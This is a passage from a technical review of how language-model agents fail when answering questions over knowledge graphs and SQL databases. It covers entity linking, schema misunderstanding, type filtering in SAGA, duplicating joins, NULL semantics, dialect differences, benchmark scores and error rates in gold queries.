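Roig suggests that training models to be helpful makes them less likely to report that they found nothing. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. When Roig told DeepSeek to examine the schema first and to answer 0 if the company was missing, its average success rate rose from 52.9% to 87.5%, and confusion over missing companies almost disappeared. Some of the gain came from the advice about the schema, so the effect of the instruction to answer 0 alone is unclear.

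For a real user, "this company is not in the database" would be a better answer than 0, which could also mean that the company is a customer with no orders.

A model that is allowed to choose no entity will miss entities that are there if it uses this option too often, as when DeepEL failed to link Washington, D.C. If it uses the option too rarely, it will return a similar company when the right one is missing.

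### Identifiers recalled from training

An agent can also skip the search and write an identifier from memory. Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* by giving 11 open-weight models one attempt to write each Wikidata query. They used 471 questions from QALD-9-plus, a version of QALD-9 that covers Wikidata. When the models received only the question, the best of them, Mistral-Large, wrote 447 valid queries, but only 30 were correct.

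In another test, the prompt supplied the correct entities and properties but with random numbers in place of their identifiers. For "Who developed Skype?", it listed `kg:6211` as Skype and `kg:1548` as developer. It didn't mention Wikidata, so nothing in the prompt called for any identifiers but the numbers supplied.

The models still wrote Wikidata identifiers. Gashkov and colleagues report this error at rates of 8% to 32% on QALD-9-plus, depending on the model, and 0% to 16% on MCWQ, a less widely used benchmark. In a query about the moons of Jupiter, for example, one model used `P2067`, Wikidata's property for mass. It can only have learned that identifier in training.

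If an agent recalls a Wikidata identifier incorrectly, the identifier may belong to another entity, and a query to Wikidata can then return a real fact about the wrong one. A private graph will normally have no match for an identifier recalled from Wikidata.

These models could not search, so the rates probably overstate the problem for agents that can. A stricter safeguard is to reject any identifier the agent has not seen during the session. Walter and Bast used this rule when they adapted their agent to link 84,907 table cells to Wikidata (*Knowledge Graph Entity Linking via Interactive Reasoning and Exploration with GRASP*). The agent won its track of a 2025 competition with an F1 of 75.8%.

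The rule stops the agent from using identifiers from memory, but it doesn't ensure that the agent chooses the right one from a list of search results. In one run, the agent had to link "Group E" in a table about the 2014 football World Cup. The search returned both the tournament's Group E and a European qualifying Group E. The agent chose correctly, but either choice would have satisfied the rule.

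### Is linking the main bottleneck?

Zong and colleagues call entity selection pivotal to answering questions from a knowledge graph, and their experiment with Triad partly supports this. When they replaced the model's choice of identifiers with plain text matching, F1 fell from 0.56 to 0.27 on LC-QuAD 1.0 and from 0.42 to 0.21 on QALD-9. F1 fell less, to 0.43 and 0.30, when they removed the model's choice among finished queries. But the first change affected relations as well as entities, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from entity selection alone.

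Gashkov and colleagues ran a more direct test by giving models the correct identifiers, unmasked, and seeing what still went wrong. On QALD-9-plus, Mistral-Large went from 30 correct queries out of 471 to 279 out of 460, so missing identifiers had been its biggest problem. On MCWQ, where some questions combine many conditions, the best model got only 24 of 155 right with every identifier supplied. The models' failures there were mostly in building the query.

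Agents that can search again seem to have less trouble with entities. Wisam and Li looked at 156 complete failures by KGVoyager, each a question on which one model scored 0 in all three runs. They used a language model to assign a main cause to each:

| Main cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent gave up | 50 |
| No valid query | 6 |
| Similar content to the gold answer, but in another form | 28 |
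| Wrong class | 11 |
| Wrong property | 9 |
| Wrong entity | 9 |
| Missing constraint | 10 |
| Incorrect join between parts of the query | 10 |
| Other, including ambiguous questions | 23 |

Only 9 of the 156 failures (6%) came from a wrong entity. Some of the 50 cases in which the agent gave up may also have begun with a name it couldn't find. Wisam and Li's example is an agent stuck in the search phase for 20 steps. If all 50 cases began that way, entities would account for 38% of the failures, but the true share is almost certainly lower because agents also search for classes and properties.

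The comparison with GRASP supports this. Wisam and Li gave GRASP its full entity index and ran it and KGVoyager on DBLP questions, which depend heavily on the names of people and papers. GRASP could find a name in a single lookup. KGVoyager took about 20% longer but had a higher F1, 67.5 against 60.8. The agents differ in other ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of linking, but a complete index was not enough to put GRASP ahead.

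Entity linking therefore looks like a serious bottleneck for systems that get one attempt at a name, and a smaller one for agents that can keep searching. The change in models since Triad may explain part of the difference. In both Triad and KGVoyager, though, the schema was a bigger problem than the names. Triad lost a larger share of relations than of entities, and KGVoyager failed 20 times because of a wrong class or property and nine times because of a wrong entity.

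## Misunderstanding the schema

An agent that has found the right record still has to find the property or column that answers the question. It has to infer from the schema what the data mean, and it can go wrong in four ways:

| What the agent must infer | Question | Plausible wrong choice | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which property carries the meaning | Where does *Casablanca* take place? | `filmingLocation` instead of `narrativeLocation` | Burbank, home of the studio |
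| Which way the relation runs | Who was Leonhard Euler's doctoral advisor? | `?person doctoralAdvisor euler` instead of `euler doctoralAdvisor ?person` | Euler's students |
| Which types the property connects | How many seats does FC Porto's stadium have? | `population`, which belongs to places where people live, instead of `maximumCapacity` | Probably nothing |
| What the organisation means by a word | How many active customers do we have? | Everyone with an open account, when the company counts only people who bought something in the last 90 days | A number that is too high |

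The stadium query is a real mistake that SPINACH, a Wikidata agent from 2024, made. It is the only one of the four that is likely to fail visibly. The others return real data, so they fail without any obvious sign of an error.

The schema can't prevent the mistake about Euler, because `doctoralAdvisor` connects one person to another and either order is valid. Relational databases have the same problem when a table refers to itself, as when `manager_id` in an employee table points to another employee. Reversing dblp's `authoredBy`, by contrast, would put a person where a publication belongs, and the query would match nothing.

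Language models sometimes reverse relations when they write queries. *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (2023) compared SQL and SPARQL queries over the same company data. The faulty SQL queries contained invented column names and joins, while the faulty SPARQL queries used real properties but sometimes in the wrong direction. *CypherBench* (2024) examined 50 failed queries from each of two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B, in Cypher, another graph query language. Reversed relations were a frequent error for both models.

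### What went wrong in SPINACH's failures

Liu and colleagues examined 20 randomly chosen forum questions on which SPINACH had an F1 below 0.05. They attributed 40% of the failures to problems with properties, 30% to complicated SPARQL, 15% to too little exploration, 10% to an unnecessary condition and 5% to formatting. In one case of an unnecessary condition, the user asked for published items, but the agent accepted only books, which excluded printed matter and legal acts. The query for Argentine films had the opposite problem, because it had no type constraint.

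With so small a sample, 40% means eight cases. In some of them the agent never found the right property, and in others it found the property but used it in the wrong place. For example, Wikidata attaches the date on which John Kasich became governor of Ohio to the statement that he held the office:

```sparql
kasich wdt:startTime ?date .
kasich p:positionHeld ?term . ?term pq:startTime ?date .
```

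The first line looks for a start date on Kasich's own record, which has none. The second gets the start date attached to each office he held. The short `wdt:` form can also cause errors because it returns only the statements that editors have ranked highest. For a country's head of government, that can mean only the current one.

Zhang and Tsuda (2026), in *SAGA*, counted SPINACH's failures on two standard benchmarks after rerunning it with gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI:

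| Cause | QALD-7 | QALD-9-plus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type conflict | 18 (64.3%) | 23 (27.7%) | 41 (36.9%) |
| Wrong entity | 2 (7.1%) | 35 (42.2%) | 37 (33.3%) |
| Wrong query structure | 8 (28.6%) | 25 (30.1%) | 33 (29.7%) |
| All failures | 28 | 83 | 111 |

A type conflict here is a query that applies a property to a subject outside the property's declared domain. These conflicts are the most common error on QALD-7 but the third most common on QALD-9-plus, so the combined figure of 36.9% is not representative of either benchmark.

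The count also understates the role of entity linking. Zhang and Tsuda put a failure under "wrong entity" only if no type check could have corrected it. In all four of their worked examples of type conflicts, the agent began by picking the wrong entity. In one, it took "WikiLeaks" to be a Christian prayer and then looked for the prayer's founder. If every type conflict began that way, wrong entities would account for 78 of the 111 failures (70%).

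A property that fits the type but has the wrong meaning, such as `filmingLocation` used for a film's setting, also does not clearly belong to any of the three categories.

### How SAGA filters properties by type

SAGA is an agent built on the same loop as SPINACH. It removes properties that don't fit an entity's type before the model can choose them.

1. Before any question arrives, SAGA builds an index of each property's domain and range. For Wikidata, it takes these from constraints that editors have declared. If a property has none, SAGA samples its uses in the graph and records the most common types. If that also yields nothing, the property stays unrestricted.
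2. When a question arrives, the model predicts the type of the answer, such as a location. SAGA uses the prediction only to favour some properties over others, because an intermediate step may have a different type from the answer.
3. When the agent opens an entity, SAGA fetches the entity's types and drops every property whose domain conflicts with them.
4. The model sees the remaining properties, each with a description and any known domain and range.
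5. SAGA keeps a record of the types of all entities and query variables so far, which the model can use in later steps.

The filter in step 3 is a single formula:

P_τ(e) = { p ∈ P(e) : δ(p) = ∅ or δ(p) ∩ τ(e) ≠ ∅ }

Here P(e) is the set of properties on entity e's record, τ(e) is the set of e's types, and δ(p) is the domain of property p. The filter keeps a property if it has no known domain or if its domain includes at least one of the entity's types. For an entity with no types, the filter would remove every property with a known domain, so SAGA skips it and has the model shorten the list instead.

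The formula does not include the range. This omission may matter little, since *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (2024) checked finished queries against an ontology and invoked rules about the domain alone 42% of the time and rules about the range alone less than 1% of the time.

One of the test questions was "Was U.S. president Jackson involved in a war?" The search for "Jackson" returned a country with 131 properties, one of which was `conflict`. The filter compared these sets:

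```
types of the country:   sovereign state, territory
domain of conflict:     character, battle, sabotage
in common:              none, so remove the property
```

The check on properties removed `conflict` and 46 others, which exposed a wrong entity. Without `conflict`, the agent searched again and found Andrew Jackson.

SPINACH kept the country and checked whether it had any conflict. The property was on the country's record, so the query should return "yes", which is also the right answer for Jackson. A type conflict therefore doesn't always produce an empty result, and the answer to a yes-or-no question can give no sign of one.

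According to the paper, Andrew Jackson's record keeps `conflict` because the property's domain includes humans. The domain printed above does not include "human", his record's type, so the list is presumably shortened. If it were complete, the formula would remove `conflict` from his record too. Any filter that compares only the names of types can wrongly remove a property in this way. For example, it would remove a property whose domain is "creative work" from a record whose type is "film", because the names differ, even though every film is a creative work.

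### What the filter gains and what it costs

Zhang and Tsuda ran both agents with gpt-oss-120B on six Wikidata benchmarks:

| Benchmark | F1, SPINACH | F1, SAGA | Empty results, SPINACH | Empty results, SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALD-7 | 44.6 | 64.9 | 22.2% | 15.6% |
| QALD-9-plus | 43.5 | 55.7 | 38.6% | 25.8% |
| QALD-10 | 41.6 | 53.0 | 32.4% | 21.9% |
| WikiWebQuestions | 34.4 | 51.5 | 75.5% | 27.0% |
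| SPINACH's forum questions | 17.0 | 20.6 | 52.4% | 49.3% |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | 25.8 | 28.3 | not reported | not reported |

SAGA had a higher F1 and a lower rate of empty results than SPINACH wherever the paper reports them. The empty results probably include intermediate queries, because SPINACH's F1 on WikiWebQuestions could not have exceeded 24.5 if 75.5% of its final answers had been empty.

A better model can matter more than the filter. With GPT-4o, SPINACH reached an F1 of 74.6 on QALD-7 and 71.6 on QALD-9-plus in its original paper, well above SAGA's scores here. A strong model may also gain less from the filter, but the study doesn't test this.

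Part of SAGA's gain came from predicting the answer type, which has little to do with domains. On LC-QuAD 2.0, its F1 on yes-or-no questions rose from 25.6 to 55.6, mainly because this prediction made the model write a yes-or-no query. On the other questions, SAGA scored one point below SPINACH.

Over the five benchmarks other than LC-QuAD 2.0, average F1 was 36.2 for SPINACH, 49.1 for SAGA, and 44.2 for SAGA without the filter. The filter therefore accounts for about five points of SAGA's 13-point lead over SPINACH.

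Zhang and Tsuda also hid some of Wikidata's declared domains from SAGA to test it with an incomplete schema. Average F1 on four benchmarks was 48.6 with all the domains, about 44 with half or three quarters of them, and 46.1 with none. Some of the variation is probably noise, since a single question on QALD-7 is worth 2.2 points, but providing more domains did not always raise F1.

The filter's main drawback is that it removes properties the agent needs. On average it deleted 25.8% of the property-value pairs on a record, but 37.9% of the properties in the gold queries were missing after filtering. These percentages measure different things, and some of the missing properties may never have been on the record the agent opened. Still, the figures provide no evidence that the filter tends to keep the properties the agent needs.

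The agent can still find a missing property through another entity, which helps explain why F1 rose. But if the right property is missing and a similar one remains, the model may use the similar one instead.

A type filter also can't distinguish between two properties that both fit the entity's type. For a question about a man's cause of death, SAGA used `causeOfDeath` and the gold query used `mannerOfDeath`, both of which apply to people. Zhang and Tsuda count this as SAGA's mistake, although `causeOfDeath` is closer to the wording of the question.

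### Choosing tables and columns

For databases, many systems do schema linking as a separate step, in which they select the tables and columns that seem relevant and give the model only those. If the selection is too narrow, the query can't be right. *AttnLink* (2026) prioritizes recall because the model has little chance of recovering a needed column once the filter has dropped it, while a few irrelevant columns do limited harm.

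In *Rethinking Schema Linking*, Nahid, Rafiei and colleagues (2025) tested four models on BIRD, a benchmark of SQL questions over realistic databases. They gave each model either the whole schema or only the tables and columns that appear in the gold query. This perfect selection raised execution accuracy by 8.6 to 11.3 points. Their own linking method achieved 27% to 67% of that gain, depending on the model.

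Even with the perfect selection, the best of these models got only 63.8% right. The selection also reveals part of the answer, since every column in it belongs in the query. These models are older, but *DualSQL* (2026) reports a similar limit for small models trained specifically for the task, which scored at most 76.5% with a perfect selection.

A real linker may not help. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) found no linking method that significantly improved accuracy on BIRD. With one 32-billion-parameter model, this was true even though a linker that compared meanings kept 96.5% of the needed tables and one that compared words kept 94.0%. The word-based linker shortened the average prompt only from 421 to 355 tokens, so there was little clutter to remove. A company with thousands of tables can't skip linking, because the whole schema won't fit in a prompt.

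In a manual review of failures, *MCI-SQL* (2026) found that the model made more errors when writing the query than when linking the question to the schema. Missed columns caused most of the linking errors, while the query-writing errors arose mainly because the model misunderstood the business logic.

### The same data under ten schemas

If a model understood what a database contains, its answers shouldn't depend on how the designer arranged the tables. Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026), in *Same Data, Different Schemas*, tested this with invented data for a social media service and a retailer. They stored the same social media data under ten schemas. One has a separate table for live streams, for example, while another keeps them with other live content and marks the difference in a column. Counting the streams then takes a different query in each:

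```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM live_streams;
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM live_content WHERE type = 'LiveStream';
```

Four models received a schema and a question and wrote one query each, with no chance to explore the data. There were 15 questions for each service. The researchers then measured how often a model's answers to the same question agreed across two schemas:

| Model family | Social media | Retail |
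|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT | 43.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 47.4% |

The retail test used some newer models and clearer questions, which probably explains the higher figures.

A model can make the same mistake under both schemas, so matching answers aren't necessarily correct. But if a question has one right answer, at least one of two different answers must be wrong. The error rate is therefore at least half the disagreement rate, or at least 15% for GPT on the retail data. Some of these errors were queries that failed to run, so not all of them would have misled a user.

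Under the schema that merges live streams with other content, Claude left out the condition on `type` and returned about 2,000 extra records. Gemini made a similar mistake when asked who had hosted the most streams. The other kinds of content have no host, so its result listed NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value, as the top host with 2,000 streams.

A person would probably notice a host called NULL, but a third error was harder to spot. The model was asked how often people had viewed each creator's content, and one schema had no separate table for creators. The model used the table of streamers, who are only some of the creators. It returned 1,480 rows instead of 2,843, and nothing in those rows shows that almost half the creators are missing.

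For the retail data, Kanchinadam and colleagues also added the conceptual design behind the schemas, including its entities and relationships, and a description of how the tables represent them. Overall disagreement fell to about 10%. They note that such a design is rarely available in practice.

### Writing down what the words mean

Even with a clear schema, a newcomer won't know what a company counts as revenue. A semantic layer records how to calculate each figure, which table to use for which question, and what the odd values mean. It can be either text in the model's prompt or software that turns a request for a defined figure into SQL.

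Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested the text form, the four kilobytes of notes that raised the accuracy of three frontier models from about half to just over two thirds. The data came from a Microsoft sample database with 25 tables. There were 20 questions at each of five levels, from simple totals to ambiguous business terms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the results against reference answers, and the researchers dropped one question because its reference query ran out of memory.

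The notes did some harm as well as good:

| Model | Right only with the notes | Right only without them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27 | 4 |

The gains are far too lopsided to be chance. They came largely from facts that no column name reveals:

- The inventory table holds a fresh count of the stock for every day. Models that added up all the days overstated the stock about a thousandfold.
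- "Sales" without further detail means online sales in this company. Models often used the table for all channels.
- A promotion key of 1 means that there was no discount, so totals of discounts must leave those rows out.
- The data end in December 2009. Models took "last quarter" to mean the one before today and found nothing.

Except for the last, these mistakes return plausible rows, and the SQL looks normal too.

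Even with the notes, about 30% of answers were wrong, often because the question needed a calculation the notes didn't cover, such as a percentile or a correlation. The notes were written by an analyst who knew the dataset but hadn't seen the final questions. Someone who knew the data less well might have left out the facts that mattered.

An agent that can run queries could check the latest date in a table. But Rumiantsau and Fokeev mention an internal experiment in which an agent with tools and equivalent knowledge did no better than a model with the schema alone. They give no details, so it is hard to know why the agent did no better.

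The software form is stricter, because it rejects a request for a figure that nobody has defined. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a 2026 benchmark by dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. When systems of this kind failed in the benchmark, they mostly refused to answer, while systems that wrote their own SQL mostly gave wrong numbers confidently.

### Choosing among 70,000 datasets

At a large company, the agent may find many tables that could each answer the question. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent for OpenAI's staff, who then had 70,000 datasets to choose from. By May 2026 there were 90,000, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*. One employee complained that many tables were nearly alike: "Some include logged-out users, some don't." If the agent picks the wrong table, its count will be accurate for that table but will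 cover the wrong group of users.

Tang, who runs the company's data infrastructure, told VentureBeat that the agent's biggest problem was finding the right table. The model would choose a table too early and start the analysis. The team now instructs it to compare more candidates and check more sources first, and Tang says that results improve the longer the model spends doing this.

The agent draws on table structures, past queries, expert descriptions, company documents, saved corrections, live queries and the code that produces each table. Xu and colleagues consider this code the best guide to what a table contains, because it shows which records the table leaves out. For example, the name of a `users` column doesn't indicate whether the code that fills it has dropped everyone who wasn't logged in.

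Tang, however, said that the agent did best with less context, provided that it was accurate and well chosen. Neither account gives error rates, so it is unclear how much each kind of context helps.

Anthropic seems to have had the same problem. In its account of its analytics system, Anthropic (2026) warns that making data easier to use often leads to overlapping tables with inconsistent definitions. WisdomAI's *Anthropic case study*, a blog post by an analytics software vendor, quotes Anthropic as saying that its agent most often failed at matching a concept to the one correct table, column and definition.

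### Is it enough to supply the schema?

Models may answer most questions correctly by writing SQL if the database is well organised. In the dbt Labs benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 90.0% right by writing SQL over tables that engineers had prepared for analysis, and GPT-5.3-Codex got 84.1%. With the semantic layer, they reached 98.2% and 100%. These scores are far above those on the retail database, although the questions also differed.

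Some schemas are too incomplete for the checks built on them to work. For instance, when a user asked SAGA for all communist countries, it opened Wikidata's entry for "sovereign state", which had no declared type. The filter therefore had nothing to compare, and SAGA listed sovereign states instead of communist ones.

Other schemas are complete but have misleading names, as with the inventory table whose rows must not be added up. An agent can sometimes discover this by looking at the data. But it can't learn from the data that "active" means a purchase within 90 days, because every customer's purchases are consistent with any definition. The agent needs a written definition it can read, or it has to ask.

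OpenAI's agent asks for clarification when a question is unclear. If the user doesn't reply, it picks a default, such as the last seven or 30 days for a question about business growth. It lists its assumptions next to the answer, so a user who meant the last quarter can notice the mismatch.

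## Queries that run but answer a different question

Even with the right tables and columns, an agent can combine them in a way that changes the answer. Suppose a shop keeps its orders in one table and the parcels it has sent in another:

```
orders              shipments
id   amount         id   order_id
1    100            11   1
2     50            12   1
                    13   2
```

The first order went out in two parcels. If a user asks for the total value of the orders shipped, the agent might write:

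```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders JOIN shipments ON shipments.order_id = orders.id;
```

A join returns one row for every matching pair. Order 1 matches two parcels, so its amount appears twice:

| Order | Parcel | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 100 |
| 1 | 12 | 100 |
| 2 | 13 | 50 |

The query returns 250 instead of 150. The database reports no error, because the SQL is valid and 250 is the correct sum of these three rows.

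The same join also gives a count of three orders instead of two and an average of 83.33 instead of 75. The largest order is still 100, so a query for the maximum would return the correct answer.

Adding `DISTINCT` inside the sum gives 150, but only by luck. `SUM(DISTINCT amount)` adds each different amount once, so if both orders were worth 100, it would return 100 instead of 200. A safer query checks that a parcel exists without joining the tables:

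```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
WHERE EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM shipments
              WHERE shipments.order_id = orders.id);
```

A join can also lose rows. An ordinary join drops every order that has no parcel, which is right for this question but wrong if the user wants the value of all orders. If a third order, worth 30, were still in the warehouse, the total for all orders would be 180, but the first query would still return 250.

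Experts make this mistake too. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited the gold queries of Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark of questions about large business databases. In four of those queries, a join or similar operation multiplied the rows, and the query did not remove the duplicates.

### The wrong path between tables

Two tables can often be joined in more than one way. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (Shen, Wan et al., 2025) gives an example from a bank database in BIRD. A model joined clients to accounts on `district_id`, which both tables contain, instead of using a third table that records which client holds which account. This join pairs every client with every account in the same district, so three clients and three accounts in one district give nine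 pairs.

A query that follows the wrong path between tables can also return a plausible list. In BIRD's copy of a programming forum, one table records who owns each post and another records who edited it. A query that uses the second table to find a user's posts returns posts that the user edited but may not have written. Jin and Zhu found this mistake in the gold queries for six questions.

### Conditions, counts and missing values

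A query with a missing condition usually returns too much, as in the query for Argentine films, while one with an unnecessary condition returns too little, as when SPINACH accepted only books as published items. The database's description can cause the mistake. In BIRD's data on Californian schools, some rows describe schools and others describe whole districts, and the column `rtype` tells them apart. The description marks this column as "unuseful", and five gold queries about schools leave it out.

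The query's condition may also be slightly wrong. For example, `BETWEEN 5 AND 10` includes both 5 and 10, but the user may have asked for only the values above 5 and below 10.

An agent writing a count query has to decide what to count. To find how many molecules have a triple bond, the models that Shen and colleagues studied often used `COUNT(*)` on a table with one row per bond. This counts a molecule with two triple bonds twice, while `COUNT(DISTINCT molecule_id)` counts it once.

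Missing values (NULL) have rules of their own. Take three products with prices of 20, 10 and NULL:

| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| `COUNT(*)` | 3 |
| `COUNT(price)` | 2, because it skips the missing price |
| `AVG(price)` | 15, the average of the two known prices |
| Products `WHERE price <> 20` | Only the one at 10, because SQL can't tell whether a missing price differs from 20 |
| The first product after `ORDER BY price` | The one with no price in SQLite, the one at 10 in PostgreSQL |

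Each of these results is correct for the query as written. Whether `AVG(price)` answers the question depends on what a missing price means. `AVG` skips missing values, so if a missing price means the product is free, it needs to be counted as 0.

### The wrong group or period

*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who asks which region had the highest average revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts. The agent may confidently return a region after computing total revenue, grouping by sales office, or using the calendar quarter instead of the company's fiscal quarter.

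The choice of calculation can easily change the winner. Say that the North has one customer, who made three payments of 100, and the South has three customers, who each made one payment of 200:

| Calculation | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 300 | 600 |
| `AVG(amount)` over payments | 100 | 200 |
| Revenue per customer | 300 | 200 |

Only the last calculation answers the question and puts the North first. `AVG(amount)` averages over payments instead of customers, though it looks right because the question contains the word "average".

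Date errors often occur at the edge of the period. Four gold queries in Spider 2.0-Snow convert the end date to a timestamp, which the database sets to midnight at the start of that day. A query for total sales from 1 to 31 July then leaves out almost all of 31 July. If sales are steady, the total is about 3% too low, which few users would notice.

The order of the steps matters too. One model, asked a question about gene expression, averaged the values and then took the logarithm, while the convention in the field is to take the logarithms first. For values of 0 and 99, with 1 added before each base-10 logarithm is taken, the model's method gives about 1.70 and the conventional one gives 1.

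### How the failures divide

Shen and colleagues sorted 4,602 wrong queries by hand into 27 types of error. The queries came from four text-to-SQL systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, and the questions came from BIRD and from Spider, an older and easier benchmark.

Semantic errors, which one can recognise only by comparing the query with the question and the schema, made up 36.1% of the errors on BIRD and 17.7% on Spider. On both datasets, about a quarter of the errors were recognisable without the question, for example because a column didn't exist. More than a third of all errors fitted no type, because the query needed a complete rewrite.

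Both models are now old, but the difference between them is still informative. One of the systems, MAC-SQL, ran on BIRD with each:

| Error | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax, or a faulty reference to a table or column | 96 | 17 |
| Wrong choice of tables | 87 | 10 |
| Searching for a value that the column can't contain | 59 | 26 |
| Wrong condition | 64 | 42 |
| Wrong columns or format in the output | 115 | 84 |
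| Counting the wrong thing | 10 | 7 |
| Missing `DISTINCT` | 4 | 5 |
| Using `=` where several values should match | 15 | 22 |
| Sorting without removing missing values | 2 | 5 |

The errors in the first row, most of which stop a query from running, fell by 82%, while wrong conditions fell by only 34%. The last three rows went up, but the numbers are too small to conclude that GPT-4o was worse in those categories. So as models improve, a larger share of their failures seems to be queries that run.

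*SQL-of-Thought* (Chaturvedi, Chadha and Bindschaedler, 2025) reports that 95% to 99% of the queries its system generated on the Spider benchmark with Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4o-mini were valid SQL, and that most failures came from a mismatch with what the user meant. The system reached 91.59% on Spider, but by the paper's description it decides whether to try again by comparing each result with the gold answer, which a deployed agent does not have.

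On harder databases, errors of logic and misunderstandings of the question are about equally common. *Text-to-SQL as Dual-State Reasoning* (Hao, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined 70 failures of its system, DSR-SQL, on Spider 2.0-Snow. It classed 27.11% of the errors as faulty logic, such as a wrong join, filter or aggregation, and 26.22% as misunderstandings of what the user wanted. The rest involved multi-step problems, schema linking and data formats. The percentages are shares of errors rather than of failed queries, since one query could contain several errors.

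The two largest categories are hard to separate. For instance, the model interpreted "frequency" as how often a text occurred, while the gold query counted combinations of repository and language. Hao and colleagues call this a misunderstanding, but a user asking the question might well have intended the model's interpretation.

The main type of failure can also change with the model. *ProSPy* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes an agent that collects data with SQL and does the final calculation in Python. On Spider 2.0, DeepSeek V3.2 failed most often at collecting the data, in 27.6% of all examples. Claude Opus 4.5 made far fewer of these errors and failed most often in the Python step, in 21.4% of all examples. The Python failures include code that crashed, so not all of them would have given the user a false answer.

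Doing the calculation in Python doesn't fix a bad join. If the data the agent collects contains order 1 twice, the Python code will also return a total of 250. But moving long calculations out of SQL seems to help, because accuracy on a sample of 110 questions fell by 19 points when the system had to do everything in SQL and had only one attempt.

### The same question in 16 dialects

Each database product has its own dialect of SQL. *UNIQL* (Gao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) provides gold queries in 16 dialects, over the same data, for the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set, the public part that researchers use for testing. Each model had one attempt at each question in each dialect.

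Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 54.63%, but its scores ranged from 37.74% on Teradata to 63.75% on Oracle. It answered only 20.14% of the questions correctly in all 16 dialects. Of the questions it got right in SQLite, it also got about a third right in all the other dialects.

Many of these failures were probably visible. For example, `YEAR(x)` works in MySQL but raises an error in SQLite. But the same query can also run in two databases and give different answers:

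- Dividing the integer 3 by 2 gives 1 in SQLite and 1.5 in MySQL.
- If a subquery returns two values after `=`, PostgreSQL raises an error, while SQLite uses the first value and ignores the second. Shen and colleagues found a query that missed one of a card's two sets this way.
- If a column name in double quotes doesn't exist, SQLite may treat it as a piece of text, so even an invented column doesn't always cause an error.

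Gao and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong answers came from queries that ran without raising an error.

### Current scores

Published scores vary widely with the benchmark:

| Benchmark | System | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD, hidden test set | AskData (2025) | 81.95% |
| BIRD, hidden test set | MCI-SQL (March 2026) | 76.41% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | ProSPy with Claude Opus 4.5 (June 2026) | 60.51% |
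| Spider 2.0-Lite, which covers three dialects | ProSPy with Claude Opus 4.5 (June 2026) | 60.15% |
| UniQL, average over 16 dialects | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, one attempt (June 2026) | 54.63% |

The AskData figure comes from Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who also cite a score of 92.96% for human experts on BIRD. Those experts, like the systems, received a written hint with each question. More capable models have come out since these tests, so the best systems of late 2026 probably score higher.

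Scoring rules also affect these figures. In an appendix, Hao and colleagues report that a revision of Spider 2.0's official scoring script raised DSR-SQL's result on Spider 2.0-Snow from 35.28% to 52.83%. Yang and colleagues compare ProSPy with the older figure, which gives ProSPy a lead of about 25 points. If they scored ProSPy with the new script, its lead under the same scoring is closer to eight points.

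BIRD's usual scoring also misses some joins that duplicate rows. Gao and colleagues point out that it converts each result to a set, which removes repeated rows. A query that lists every order twice can therefore pass, although a query that sums the same rows fails. UniQL's scoring keeps the duplicates.

### When the gold query is wrong

Some errors that benchmarks record are mistakes in the benchmark itself. In the study by Shen and colleagues, 15.4% of all queries had an unreliable verdict, about half of them because the gold query was wrong.

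Jin and Zhu looked for such faults directly. An AI reviewer tested each gold query against the database, SQL experts checked every problem it reported, and the experts then searched for similar mistakes elsewhere. Other audits have used different methods and found different rates:

| Audit | Questions | Share judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Zhu | 498 from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of the development set | 52.8% |
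| Jin and Zhu | The 121 in Spider 2.0-Snow with public gold queries | 62.8% |
| Manual audit cited in *SALUS* | BIRD development set | 50.1% |
| Manual audit cited in *SALUS* | Spider test set | 37.7% |
| MCI-SQL | BIRD development set | 26.9% |
| NL2SQL-BUGs, cited in *SALUS* | BIRD development set | 6.9% |
| *Certified Against Which Oracle?* | 508 text-to-SQL questions | 17.5% |

*SALUS* (October 2026) is the most recent of these papers. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) estimates its 17.5% figure from a human audit of suspected faults. *MCI-SQL* bases its share on the 412 questions that its researchers corrected.

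Estimates of the fault rate in BIRD's development set range from 7% to 50%, depending largely on what counts as a fault. Jin and Zhu count ambiguous questions as faulty, even when the gold query follows a reasonable reading. About 30% of the faulty questions in BIRD Mini-Dev were ambiguous. The most common problem, found in 58%, was an annotator misunderstanding the data or the schema. Similar misunderstandings often cause errors by agents.

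Other faults in gold queries are indisputable. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) describes a gold query that returns card identifiers instead of the requested names. Shen and colleagues found another that should identify the fastest racing driver but sorts speeds as text, which puts 91.610 above 257.320.

Corrections have been slow. *SALUS* found 68 errors in a random sample of 200 questions, and 47 of them remained in an updated release.

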